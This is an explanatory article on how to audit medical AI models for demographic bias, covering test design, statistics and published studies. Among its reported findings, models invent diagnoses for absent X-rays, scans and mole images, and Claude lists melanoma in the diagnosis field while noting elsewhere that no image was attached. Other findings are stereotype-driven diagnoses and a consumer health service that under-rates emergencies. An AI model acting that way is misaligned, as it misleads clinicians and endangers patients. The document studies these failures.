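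On questions about one characteristic, the best open models averaged 22 with the plain question and 41 with the list. The scores fell to 17 and 33 on questions that combined two to five characteristics, such as the chance of diabetes given someone's age, sex and weight. Giving everyone the national average would have scored 46 on a selection of these harder questions, and none of the models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, clearly beat that. Letting GPT-4.1 search the web didn't raise its score on 11 tasks where it had scored zero. Stated rates seem to show what a model has learned better than yes-or-no answers do, but on this evidence clinicians shouldn't rely on them without checking.

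Models can also understate real differences between groups. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) gave four inexpensive models 120 demographic profiles with no symptoms and asked them to fill in a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as a person with that profile statistically would. The 28,800 responses averaged 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with US survey data. Black adults scored 0.33 points above White adults in the survey but 0.13 points below them in the simulation, where the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small Hispanic–White gap also disappeared. But the gap between people with low and high incomes grew from 2.0 points in the survey to 4.8 in the simulation. An audit that looked only for exaggerated racial differences would have missed both the understated racial gaps and the exaggerated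 income gap.

### Diagnoses from a missing image

Vohra's missing-image study used the demographics-only method on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt asked for a final diagnosis from one attached chest X-ray, brain MRI scan or picture of a skin mole, but no image was attached. In the neutral version, the user gave no personal details. In the other 12 versions, the user claimed to be 32 or 65 years old, a man or a woman, and white, Black or "brown". Running each version 100 times for each model and image type took 11,700 calls.

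To measure how far the demographic details changed the answers, Vohra used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*:

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*i*) log₂[*P*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*i*) log₂[*Q*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)]

Here *i* runs over the possible answers, including declining to diagnose, and *M*(*i*) is the average of *P*(*i*) and *Q*(*i*). The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

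In the melanoma result described earlier, Claude declined 100% of the time when given no personal details. For a 65-year-old white man, it answered melanoma 94% of the time and declined 6% of the time. The average of the two distributions is therefore 53% declining and 47% melanoma. The first sum is log₂(1/0.53), or 0.92. The second is 0.06 × log₂(0.06/0.53) + 0.94 × log₂(0.94/0.47), or 0.75. The JSD is the average of the two sums, 0.83, which is the highest value in the study. It would have been the same if Claude had named acne instead of melanoma, because the JSD measures how much the answers changed, not whether the change made medical sense.

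GPT-5.4 was affected most widely. It invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of image type and patient, with a median JSD of 0.31. It named sarcoidosis in 77% of its chest X-ray answers for 32-year-old Black patients, both men and women. Without patient details, its most common chest X-ray diagnosis was pneumonia, at 7%. It also named sarcoidosis in 53% of answers for young white women, but for young white men it mostly named a collapsed lung.

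Claude declined to answer in most situations, but when it did answer, its response depended heavily on the patient's demographics. It named sarcoidosis in 43% of its answers for young Black men and 13% for young Black women, and declined to interpret anyone else's chest X-ray. One answer gave the diagnosis as "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)".

Gemini's result was close to null. It seldom offered a diagnosis for anyone, and its median JSD was 0.01. Its highest was 0.045, below the 0.10 threshold Vohra had set in advance for a notable effect. Declining is the right response to a missing image, but these refusals don't show what the model's priors are, so Gemini might still favour certain diagnoses for certain groups when it has an image to interpret.

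Rewording a prompt inevitably changes a model's answers somewhat. Vohra reworded the prompt that had produced the most invented diagnoses from each model, and the largest JSD between versions was 0.08 for Claude, 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.02 for Gemini. The demographic effect was 10 to 14 times as large for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 3 times as large for Gemini. But changing just one word, "mole" to "lesion", stopped all of Claude's melanoma diagnoses, so an audit that used only "lesion" would have missed them. The same change had almost no effect on GPT-5.4. For a 65-year-old "brown" woman, it named seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in 62% of answers about a mole and 65% of answers about a lesion.

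The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the reasoning field contained a note that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still listed melanoma. GPT-5.4's 77 sarcoidosis answers for young Black men contained no such note. Someone reading Claude's reasoning would probably count those 62 answers as refusals, but hospital software that copies only the diagnosis field into a patient's record would store a suspected melanoma. An audit therefore has to check the field that the hospital's software will use.

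### Demographics alone in diabetes prediction

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used hospital notes to predict who would soon be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was slightly more accurate when the prompt included the patient's demographics. To test the model's assumptions about demographic groups, the researchers gave it a single fact about a patient, such as race or sex, and no medical information.

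Some of the model's answers agreed with US data, in which diagnosed diabetes is most common in Black adults and least common in White adults. Others contained the opposite claim, attributed to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The answers also conflicted on whether men or women are at higher risk. A single question can't establish the model's prior when its answers are this inconsistent.

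The researchers then compared predictions from the full notes with and without demographics. For each group, the table shows the percentage-point difference between the share of future diabetes patients the model correctly flagged in that group and the share it correctly flagged in everyone else.

| Hospital and group | Without demographics | With demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, Black | −23 | −3 |
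| Boston, White | +12 | −8 |
| Boston, Hispanic | +9 | +9 |
| Boston, Asian | +6 | +41 |
| Private US hospital, Black | +3 | +13 |
| Private US hospital, White | −3 | −8 |

In Boston, adding demographics nearly closed the gap for Black patients but opened a 41-point gap in favour of Asian patients. That gap may depend on a few people, because the test had only 291 patients and Asian patients were the smallest group. At the private hospital, adding demographics widened the racial gaps.

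The test patients with and without diabetes had been matched on age, sex and race, so race was almost no help in predicting who would develop the disease. Real base rates can't justify the shifts in this test, though some of those shifts might be reasonable in an ordinary hospital population. A small gain in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is using demographics well.

### Telling an accurate prior from a stereotype

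An accurate prior and a stereotype usually shift a diagnosis in the same direction, as with melanoma in older white men, so the size of the shift is more informative than its direction.

Sarcoidosis affects well under 1% of Black Americans, and the most likely result of a chest X-ray at age 32 is normal. GPT-5.4's 77% is therefore far too high, whatever its source. The difference between groups needs a separate check. Melanoma is roughly twice as common in older white men as in older white women. GPT-5.4 named it in 40% of answers for the men and 30% for the women, so both rates were much too high, but the ratio between them was no larger than the real one. Claude named it in 94% of answers for the men and 5% for the women. Part of that gap reflects differences in when Claude gave an answer at all, so it isn't a clean estimate of the risk ratio Claude assumes.

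The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when the auditor compares many diseases, including some that are equally common in both groups. For each disease, the auditor works out the real risk ratio and the model's. If the model's priors are accurate, the two ratios will roughly agree. If the model exaggerates real differences, its ratios will be in the right direction but too far from 1, as with rheumatoid arthritis. If its ratio is far from 1 for a disease like heart failure, where the real ratio is about 1, disease rates don't explain the gap. The real rates must describe the people who will use the tool, at the right ages. Where doctors have underdiagnosed a group, the rates should come from surveys that tested every participant.

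Changing the stated population is another useful check, because an accurate prior should change with it. When Zack and colleagues' prompts mentioned Norway, GPT-4 invented more White patients for most diseases, but Black patients were still heavily overrepresented in sarcoidosis. Norway's population is mostly White, and Scandinavia has some of the highest sarcoidosis rates in the world, so GPT-4 seems to have wrongly applied an American association to Norway. Its diagnoses of complete cases also suggest a mismatch with real disease rates, since it didn't consistently rank the correct disease higher for the groups in which that disease is more common.

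## Designing a test for demographic bias

A model with an inaccurate demographic prior may stop relying on it once it has a patient's symptoms and test results, so an auditor also needs to test the model on complete cases. In a paired test, the auditor gives the model the same case twice, changing only the patient's demographics. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes. A careless test can easily find bias that isn't there or miss bias that is, and these steps guard against the commonest mistakes:

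1. Choose cases in which clinicians agree that the attribute is irrelevant, and a second set in which it should matter.
2. Write the pairs so that nothing else changes.
3. Convey identity by stating it, and separately by using several names per group.
4. Fix the sampling seed where the system allows it.
5. Measure the rerun floor, the share of answers that change when the identical prompt is run again.
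6. Correct for multiple comparisons.
7. Decide in advance how small a difference would be too small to matter.
8. Read the structured output as well as the prose.

### Choosing the cases

Exam questions are a convenient source of test cases because each has one right answer. *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and kept 801, removing those that had no patient, needed an image, or had an answer that sex or race might affect. Fixed rules and GPT-4o did the filtering, and four reviewers, two of them with medical training, checked the finished cases. Automated filtering is quick, but GPT-4o may have the same mistaken associations that the test is meant to find. It is safer to have at least two clinicians judge each case independently.

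The cases should also leave the model room to change its answer. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases through a medical agent ten times each and recorded six decisions per case. Of the 96 decisions, 75 were the same in all ten runs. A test built only from clear-cut cases would find little bias in almost any model. The cases also shouldn't contain the answer. In a pilot for their pain-management audit, Young and Matthews included the patient's pain rating in each case and asked four models to judge the pain. The models copied the patient's number in 61% to 100% of their answers.

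The second set of cases checks that the model uses demographics when it should. For example, a model fails if it gives a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same headache the same probability of giant cell arteritis. Clinicians should write down the expected direction and rough size of each change in probability before anyone runs the model.

An auditor also needs to know that the test can detect an effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex and asked two Llama models "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. Adding a year to the patient's age, which is irrelevant to the question, had almost no effect.

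### Writing the pairs

The two versions should differ only in their demographic words, including any pronouns. Xiao and colleagues also added background text written to provoke bias. With that text, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 18.7 percentage points between White and Black patients, compared with 4.2 points on an earlier set of questions in which only the label changed. The test can't show whether the added text exposed a bias that a bare label doesn't trigger or interfered with the model's answers in other ways.

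*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase about the patient to a case and compares the model's answer with its answer to the original case. The difference between the answers includes the effect of adding any phrase at all. Giving both versions a phrase of similar length avoids this problem. The audit's prompt also told the models to ignore race, insurance and other non-clinical facts. Its results therefore apply to systems with that instruction, and an auditor should use the hospital's own prompt.

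Even a swap that changes only the patient's demographics alters the wording of a case, and models are sensitive to wording. Yang and colleagues gave 919 exam cases to DeepSeek-R1. Its answer changed in 14.9% of them when they changed the patient's sex, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. They therefore recommend adding a paraphrased version of each case, with about as many words changed as in the demographic swap. In their tests of two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects of changing the patient's sex or writing style were larger than the models' random variation, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Comparing against a paraphrase can be too strict, because the paraphrase may accidentally change the medical meaning.

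The two versions should go to the model in separate conversations. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models identical applications side by side under four different names. The models ranked them equal every time, but when asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of bias or fairness in 89% of cases. A tie in such an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model would treat patients who arrive one at a time.

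### Stated cues and names

Stating the patient's demographics outright ("a 38-year-old Black woman") makes them clear to the model, but doctors' notes rarely open this way, and developers may have trained the model to be careful around such labels. Using a name is more natural, but a name also conveys age, class and region.

Changing the cue that signals a person's demographic group can reverse a test's result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, conveying the user's race through a statement, a first name, an earlier conversation or dialect. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and topic, at least two cues indicated racial bias in opposite directions. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and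 reporting each one separately, because an average would hide these disagreements.

If changing the patient's name doesn't change a model's answers, the names may have conveyed too little about race. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black 99% of the time when the prompt said so, but 9% to 36% of the time when it had only a name, depending on the list of names used. An auditor can check for this by asking the model to guess the patient's race in a separate conversation. The check isn't conclusive, because a cue can affect a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer race from it. OLMo2-7B never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its answers than in those of the other two models.

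Using one name per group is risky because a model may respond oddly to that name. In the pain audit, gemma3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The audit used two White male names, and the difference was 0.13 points on a 10-point scale against "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 against "Todd Walsh". Young and Matthews didn't test this formally, but if they had used only Greg Baker, they could have reported a response to one name as a general bias. Larger sets of names seem to average out such quirks. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists with 50 names per group, and the lists produced almost identical patterns despite having few names in common.

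### Seeds and the rerun floor

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence, so giving both versions of a case the same seed should remove some of the chance variation between them. In the pain audit, this helped in only half of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, and in none of those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. Some services, including OpenAI's for GPT-5.2, don't accept a seed. The auditor then has to rely on more cases or repeated runs.

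The rerun floor can be high. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main test, two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its floor. Auditors therefore need to measure the floor for their own system and for each kind of decision.

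Swapped pairs can be compared with reruns only if both use seeds in the same way. When ministral-3 14B decided whether to recommend a strong opioid, its answer changed in 17.1% of reruns with a new seed. Changing the patient's stated identity altered 7.6% of answers when both versions had the same seed and 18.8% when they had different seeds. Only the 18.8% can be compared with the 17.1%, because both include the effect of changing the seed.

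Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't always remove the floor. It did for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial service still changed its answer in 2.3% of comparisons. A test at zero is also misleading if the hospital runs the tool at a higher temperature. At zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so a drop in that answer's probability from 51% to 49% reverses the output, while a drop from 95% to 60% doesn't change it.

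For every run, the auditor should save the field that the hospital's software will read, because it can contradict the model's prose, as it did when Claude diagnosed missing images. The auditor should also count blank or unusable answers by group. If a model fails to answer more often for one group than another, dropping those cases will hide the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests a model that decides whether emergency patients need urgent care. The auditor uses 1,000 cases in which sex is medically irrelevant and presents each patient once as a man and once as a woman. The model's answer differs between the two versions in 120 cases, a flip rate of 12%. The auditor also reruns identical prompts, half with the male version and half with the female one, and 90 of 1,000 answers change, a rerun floor of 9%. The flip rate exceeds the rerun floor by 3 percentage points.

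That doesn't mean sex affects 3% of patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why with a short piece of algebra. If the model calls a patient urgent with probability *p* as a man and *q* as a woman, the chance that the two answers differ is:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The term with the ½ is the average rerun floor for the two versions, so the swap adds only the square of its effect. An excess of 3 points could mean that sex shifts every patient's probability by about 17 points, some up and some down, since 0.17² is about 0.03. It could also mean a shift of 75 points for about 5% of patients and none for the rest. A uniform shift of 4 points would add only 0.04² = 0.0016, or fewer than two extra changes in 1,000 pairs, so a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence that a model is fair.

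The direction of the changes is more informative.

| | Urgent as a woman | Not urgent as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent as a man | 500 | 80 |
| Not urgent as a man | 40 | 380 |

Of the 120 changes, 80 are towards less urgent care for the woman and 40 are towards more urgent care. The share of patients the model classifies as urgent therefore falls from 58% to 54%, a net shift of (80 − 40)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

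McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. It ignores the 880 pairs in which the answers agree. If sex had no effect, each of the other 120 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

(80 − 40)² / (80 + 40) = 13.3

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 13.3 or more about 3 times in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift is 1.9 to 6.1 points. If the 120 changes had split 62 to 58, the flip rate would have been the same, but the statistic would have been 0.13 and the net shift 0.4 points.

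The test assumes 1,000 different cases, because running ten cases 100 times each would mostly measure the peculiarities of those ten. Opposite effects can cancel out, for instance if the model underrates chest pain in women and depression in men. The auditor should therefore plan separate analyses for the main types of complaint. If the answer changes in about 12% of pairs, an audit needs roughly 600 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 4 percentage points, and about 2,350 to detect a shift of 2 points.

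### Multiple comparisons and equivalence margins

An audit that compares several groups, models and decisions will find some differences by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 independent comparisons with no real differences would produce about 50 false alarms. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm in a set of comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results counted as significant (the false discovery rate).

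An audit that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Ahmed and Sadka, in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, found no significant differences in accuracy across 4,659 exam questions with varied sex, race and age. They also reported that the smallest effect they could reliably have detected was about 0.057, which was larger than any they observed. Their result is good evidence against large gaps but doesn't rule out small ones.

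An equivalence test supports a stronger claim. The auditor chooses a margin, such as 3 percentage points, and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. For the 62 to 58 split, the interval runs from −1.4 to 2.2 points. The model therefore passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 2, so an auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can determine the result.

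Vohra and Ravikiran audited models in hiring, lending and medical triage, using only names as demographic cues. They set the margins for ruling out a difference before running the follow-up tests. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. When the models rated triage cases one at a time, the results ruled out a difference of 0.09 points on a five-point scale. When the models ranked four patients against each other, the results were too imprecise to rule out even a difference three times the chosen margin of 0.067 places, so the null result is convincing only for the ratings.

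### The pain-management audit

US doctors give Black patients less pain relief than White patients, so pain is an obvious place to look for inherited bias. Young and Matthews' November 2026 audit follows most of the steps above and is a good model for other auditors. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations, running some models with reasoning both on and off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and many open models. Every configuration assessed six short cases written for the audit, and 17 of the configurations also assessed 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician.

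Young and Matthews presented each patient as a man and as a woman of each of four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), with race either stated or implied by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on opioid treatment. For the Q-Pain cases, this meant deciding whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. They compared every other identity with a White man on the same case, using the same seed where possible. They collected 58,080 answers and paid about $15 for access to the commercial services.

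None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the false discovery rate, and only 25 had an uncorrected *p*-value below 0.05. A less strict correction within each configuration left six significant differences. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered a Black patient an opioid more often. The largest differences were 0.17 points on the pain scale and 10 percentage points in opioid offers. The audit had no paraphrase comparison, so it can't show that these differences were due to race rather than wording.

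All the pain ratings were equivalent within one point, about half the change that matters clinically. The Q-Pain results show that the opioid decisions were less certain.

| Q-Pain decision | Equivalent within the wider margin | Equivalent within the narrower margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 of 238 (1 point) | 237 of 238 (0.25 points) |
| Opioid offered | 229 of 238 (10 percentage points) | 170 of 238 (5 percentage points) |
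| High dose given | 222 of 238 (10 percentage points) | 118 of 238 (5 percentage points) |

The audit could have missed differences of about 20 percentage points in the first four models' opioid recommendations on the six shorter cases. Six cases are too few for this kind of test, however many times a model answers them. Even if all six showed a difference in the same direction, the *p*-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03, which is not significant after correction for seven comparisons.

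Answers varied far more between models than between patients. For the same White man, one model chose the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Gemma 3 12B chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when run through a commercial service than when a compressed copy ran on a local computer, although its pain ratings hardly changed. A hospital that audits one version of a model and installs another may therefore get quite different treatment advice from the advice it audited.

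The audit has some weaknesses. Young and Matthews didn't register their plan in advance, and they added the equivalence analysis after a first draft. No clinician reviewed the six shorter cases. On Q-Pain, 9 of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often. The result is strong evidence that these models don't rate pain differently by race or sex in short, tidy cases, but it is weaker evidence about opioids and doesn't cover long hospital notes.

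### Accuracy and calibration on real patients

A paired test keeps the patient's findings fixed, so it can't detect errors that arise because findings differ between groups. Suppose a model misses heart attacks that occur without chest pain, and women have these more often than men. The model would give a man and a woman with identical symptoms the same diagnosis and pass the paired test, but it would still miss more heart attacks in women. To find this error, the auditor has to run the model on real patients and compare its answers with their confirmed diagnoses.

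For each group, the auditor should report sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model flags), the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags) and predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are ill). If the model gives probabilities, the auditor should also check calibration, which means that among patients given a 10% risk, about 10% should have the disease in every group. To avoid label bias, the outcomes should come from tests that everyone had. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points requires about 250 people with the disease in each group, or about 5,000 people per group if 5% have it.

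Outcome checks can miss bias too. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases. Changing the patient's sex altered the urgency level in 12.0% of pairs, and the model rated the female version less urgent about twice as often as the male version. That is a net shift of about 4 percentage points, similar to the worked example. Yet among patients assigned the same urgency level, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points, within the audit's limit of 3. Someone who checked only admissions would have passed the model. Admission is also a doctor's decision, so it may contain the same bias.

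### Why a model can't meet every fairness standard

Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 5% of another, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a predictive value of 50% in both. Among 1,000 people in each group, the results would be:

| | Group with 20% prevalence | Group with 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Ill people flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy people flagged | 160 | 40 |
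| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 160/800 = 20% | 40/950 = 4% |

A healthy person in the first group is nearly five times as likely to get a false alarm, even though the model finds the same share of the disease in both groups and a positive result means the same thing. This follows from the arithmetic:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value]

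If two groups have equal sensitivity and predictive value, their false-positive rates must differ whenever prevalence does. Raising the second group's rate to 20% would mean flagging 190 healthy people along with the 40 ill ones, and its predictive value would fall to 17%. Lowering the first group's rate to 4% while keeping its predictive value at 50% would cut its sensitivity to 17%. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Chouldechova that such conflicts are unavoidable when prevalence differs, except in special cases such as a model that makes no mistakes.

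The auditor has to decide before the test which errors matter most. If the next step is a cheap and harmless test for a dangerous disease, equal sensitivity across groups should usually take priority. If a positive result leads straight to surgery, positive predictive value matters more, because it measures what proportion of the people having the operation need it.

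## What tests of diagnosis and triage have found

Some published tests on complete cases have found large differences by patients' race or sex, while others have found none. The number of answers a study collected is a poor guide to its reliability, because thousands of answers can come from a handful of badly chosen cases.

### Studies that found differences

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit, tested nine models on 500 emergency cases. Each case had a control version with no social details and 23 versions that added a race, income level, housing status, gender identity or sexual orientation. In September 2024, the researchers tested GPT-4o and eight open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2. They asked each model how urgent the case was, what tests and treatment the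 patient needed, and whether the patient should have a mental health assessment, and collected 432,000 answers across all versions. The final version of the study, published in 2025, had 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions, and more than 1.7 million answers.

The biggest differences in the 2024 results were in recommendations for mental health assessments. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for a homeless patient than for the control patient, and Qwen 2 72B's score for recommending one was 36% higher for bisexual patients. Some of the difference for homeless patients may be reasonable, since mental illness is more common among homeless people. It is harder to see why a bisexual patient with abdominal pain would need a psychiatric assessment more than anyone else with the same pain.

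Differences in urgency were tiny. Averaged over the nine models, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points *more* likely than control patients to be rated urgent. This may not be a response to identity, because every version except the control had an added phrase, which may account for some of the difference. All 23 groups were also compared with the same control answers, so if those happened to be slightly low, every group would look slightly high. When the models were tested individually, only two of the nine had a significant difference in urgency, although 207 comparisons (23 groups in nine models) would produce about ten significant results by chance at the 5% threshold.

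Xiao and colleagues found much bigger gaps in their exam-question test. Even the least biased of the five models they tested, GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025), was over 10 percentage points more accurate for privileged patients (White, male or wealthy) than for unprivileged ones (Black, female or poor). The gap for the worst model was over 28 points. The gaps reported for a later version of the test, FairMedQA, range from 3 to 19 points.

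These gaps probably overstate what would happen with ordinary notes, because the test favours background text that has already misled GPT-4o-mini. One model wrote a description of the patient that was meant to provoke bias, a second worked it into the question, and GPT-4o-mini answered. If the description hadn't provoked bias, the first model could revise it up to twice. The results are useful for considering the worst case, but they aren't an estimate of how often a hospital's model will go wrong.

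*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* used 50 cases in which clinicians had judged sex to be uninformative. For each case, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model listed the five most likely diagnoses ten times for a male patient and ten times for a female one. The study combined each set of ten lists into one. At a medium sampling temperature, the male and female lists contained different diagnoses in 58% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o-mini.

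A pair counts as different in those percentages if even one diagnosis appears on only one list. The study also reports the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67. The averages ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.78 for Gemini, so the lists typically differed by about one diagnosis.

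The bigger problem is that the study never compared two male lists for the same case, so it can't show how much the lists differ by chance. If each of the five diagnoses had a 15% chance of being replaced at random, the two lists would differ in 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56% of cases even if sex had no effect. Combining ten answers should reduce this randomness, but the study doesn't measure how much is left. A lot seems to remain. Raising the temperature adds randomness but no information about the patient's sex, and GPT-4o-mini's similarity score fell from 0.76 to 0.50 when the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

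The study's other experiment, which left out the patient's sex and made the models guess it, is more convincing. All four guessed male every time for heart and urology cases and female every time for psychiatry and rheumatology cases, though each specialty had only one or two cases. The models do associate specialties with a sex, but they guessed much less often when allowed to decline. GPT-4o-mini always declined, Claude declined 84% of the time and DeepSeek 58%.

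*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) guards better against chance results by repeating each test. It gave 19 teaching cases to three Chinese models, Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite and Baichuan2-turbo, and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Each model answered every combination 25 times, for 45,600 answers in all. Changing the patient's characteristics shifted the rank of the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. Sex affected the rank in eight of those cases and ethnicity (Han or minority) in seven.

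The shifts didn't consistently favour either sex or any ethnic group, and most were small. Of the 121 diagnoses that experts had listed for the cases, 37 changed rank with the patient's sex, by 0.45 places on average. In one case of acid reflux, the models ranked reflux higher for women (3.2 against 4.0 for men) and a blood clot in the lung higher for men (5.7 against 6.4 for women). Averaging over all the cases would hide both differences. The study found no significant differences in advice to have a scan, but the models advised sending uninsured patients elsewhere 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The researchers suggest that this reflects the economics of Chinese hospitals, where turning away patients who can't pay limits financial risk.

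### The eating-disorder study

The most extreme odds ratios come from McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote 1,152 descriptions of a patient with an eating problem. Half were clear cases of anorexia nervosa, and half were deliberately ambiguous. Each began with a sentence or two giving the patient's sex, race, age group, income and English ability, and whether the patient lived in a city. The team asked ten models from five companies for a single diagnosis in each case. The oldest model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The team collected Claude's answers in February 2026 and the rest in October 2025.

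The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case, so demographics made no difference there. In the ambiguous cases they diagnosed it 23.6% of the time on average, and the rate varied greatly with the patient's demographics.

| Patient | Share given anorexia | Odds ratio for anorexia | Odds ratio for depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Black | 15.6% | 0.51 | 6.09 |
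| Latine | 7.4% | 0.20 | 9.57 |
| Asian | 46.4% | 2.88 | 0.50 |
| Male | 29.8% | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Female | 17.5% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Real disease rates don't explain this pattern. Anorexia is several times as common in women as in men, so an accurate prior would have raised the odds for women, not halved them. McCalla and colleagues set out to test the clinical stereotype of anorexia as a disease of thin, rich White girls. The results fit that stereotype only on income, with the models diagnosing anorexia more often in richer patients (27.2% against 20.1%).

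It's also unclear which answers were wrong. The ambiguous example printed in the paper describes a patient with flat mood, poor appetite and a recent stressful event, who denies being preoccupied with food or weight. Those details count against anorexia and fit depression fairly well. If the other ambiguous cases were similar, the low anorexia rate for Latine patients may be closer to correct than the high rate for Asian patients. The study had no reference diagnosis for these cases, so it can show that answers differed between groups but not which group got the worse answers.

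The sixfold odds ratio for depression in Black patients comes entirely from the difference between Black and White women. None of the models diagnosed depression in a White woman in any of 720 answers. White patients as a whole got this diagnosis 24.8% of the time, so White men must have got it about 50% of the time. Black men were less likely than White men to get it, with an odds ratio of 0.48 in a second analysis in the paper, which implies a rate of about 32%. Since the overall rate for Black patients was 62%, the rate for Black women must have been about 92%.

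It would be strange for ten models from five companies to share a stereotype like that. A simpler explanation is that the clinical wording differed between the groups. McCalla and colleagues report that the wording was identical within each matched pair, but each section of a case had several possible phrasings, so the text could have differed between pairs. The cases are public, so someone could check this in an afternoon. Until then, the study is decent evidence that bias has little effect on clear cases, but much weaker evidence about how race affects model outputs in ambiguous ones.

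### The ChatGPT Health study

ChatGPT Health is OpenAI's consumer health service, and people can ask it how urgently they need care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on January 9–11, 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, varying race, sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether a statement played down the symptoms. Half of the 960 answers were for clear cases with one correct level of urgency, and the other half were for borderline cases with two acceptable levels.

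The best-known result of Ramaswamy and colleagues' study is that in 52% of answers to clear emergencies (33 of 64), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. Those 64 answers covered only two illnesses, and most of the errors were about asthma. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. After a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those answers right. Across all six illnesses, the failure rate would be 17%.

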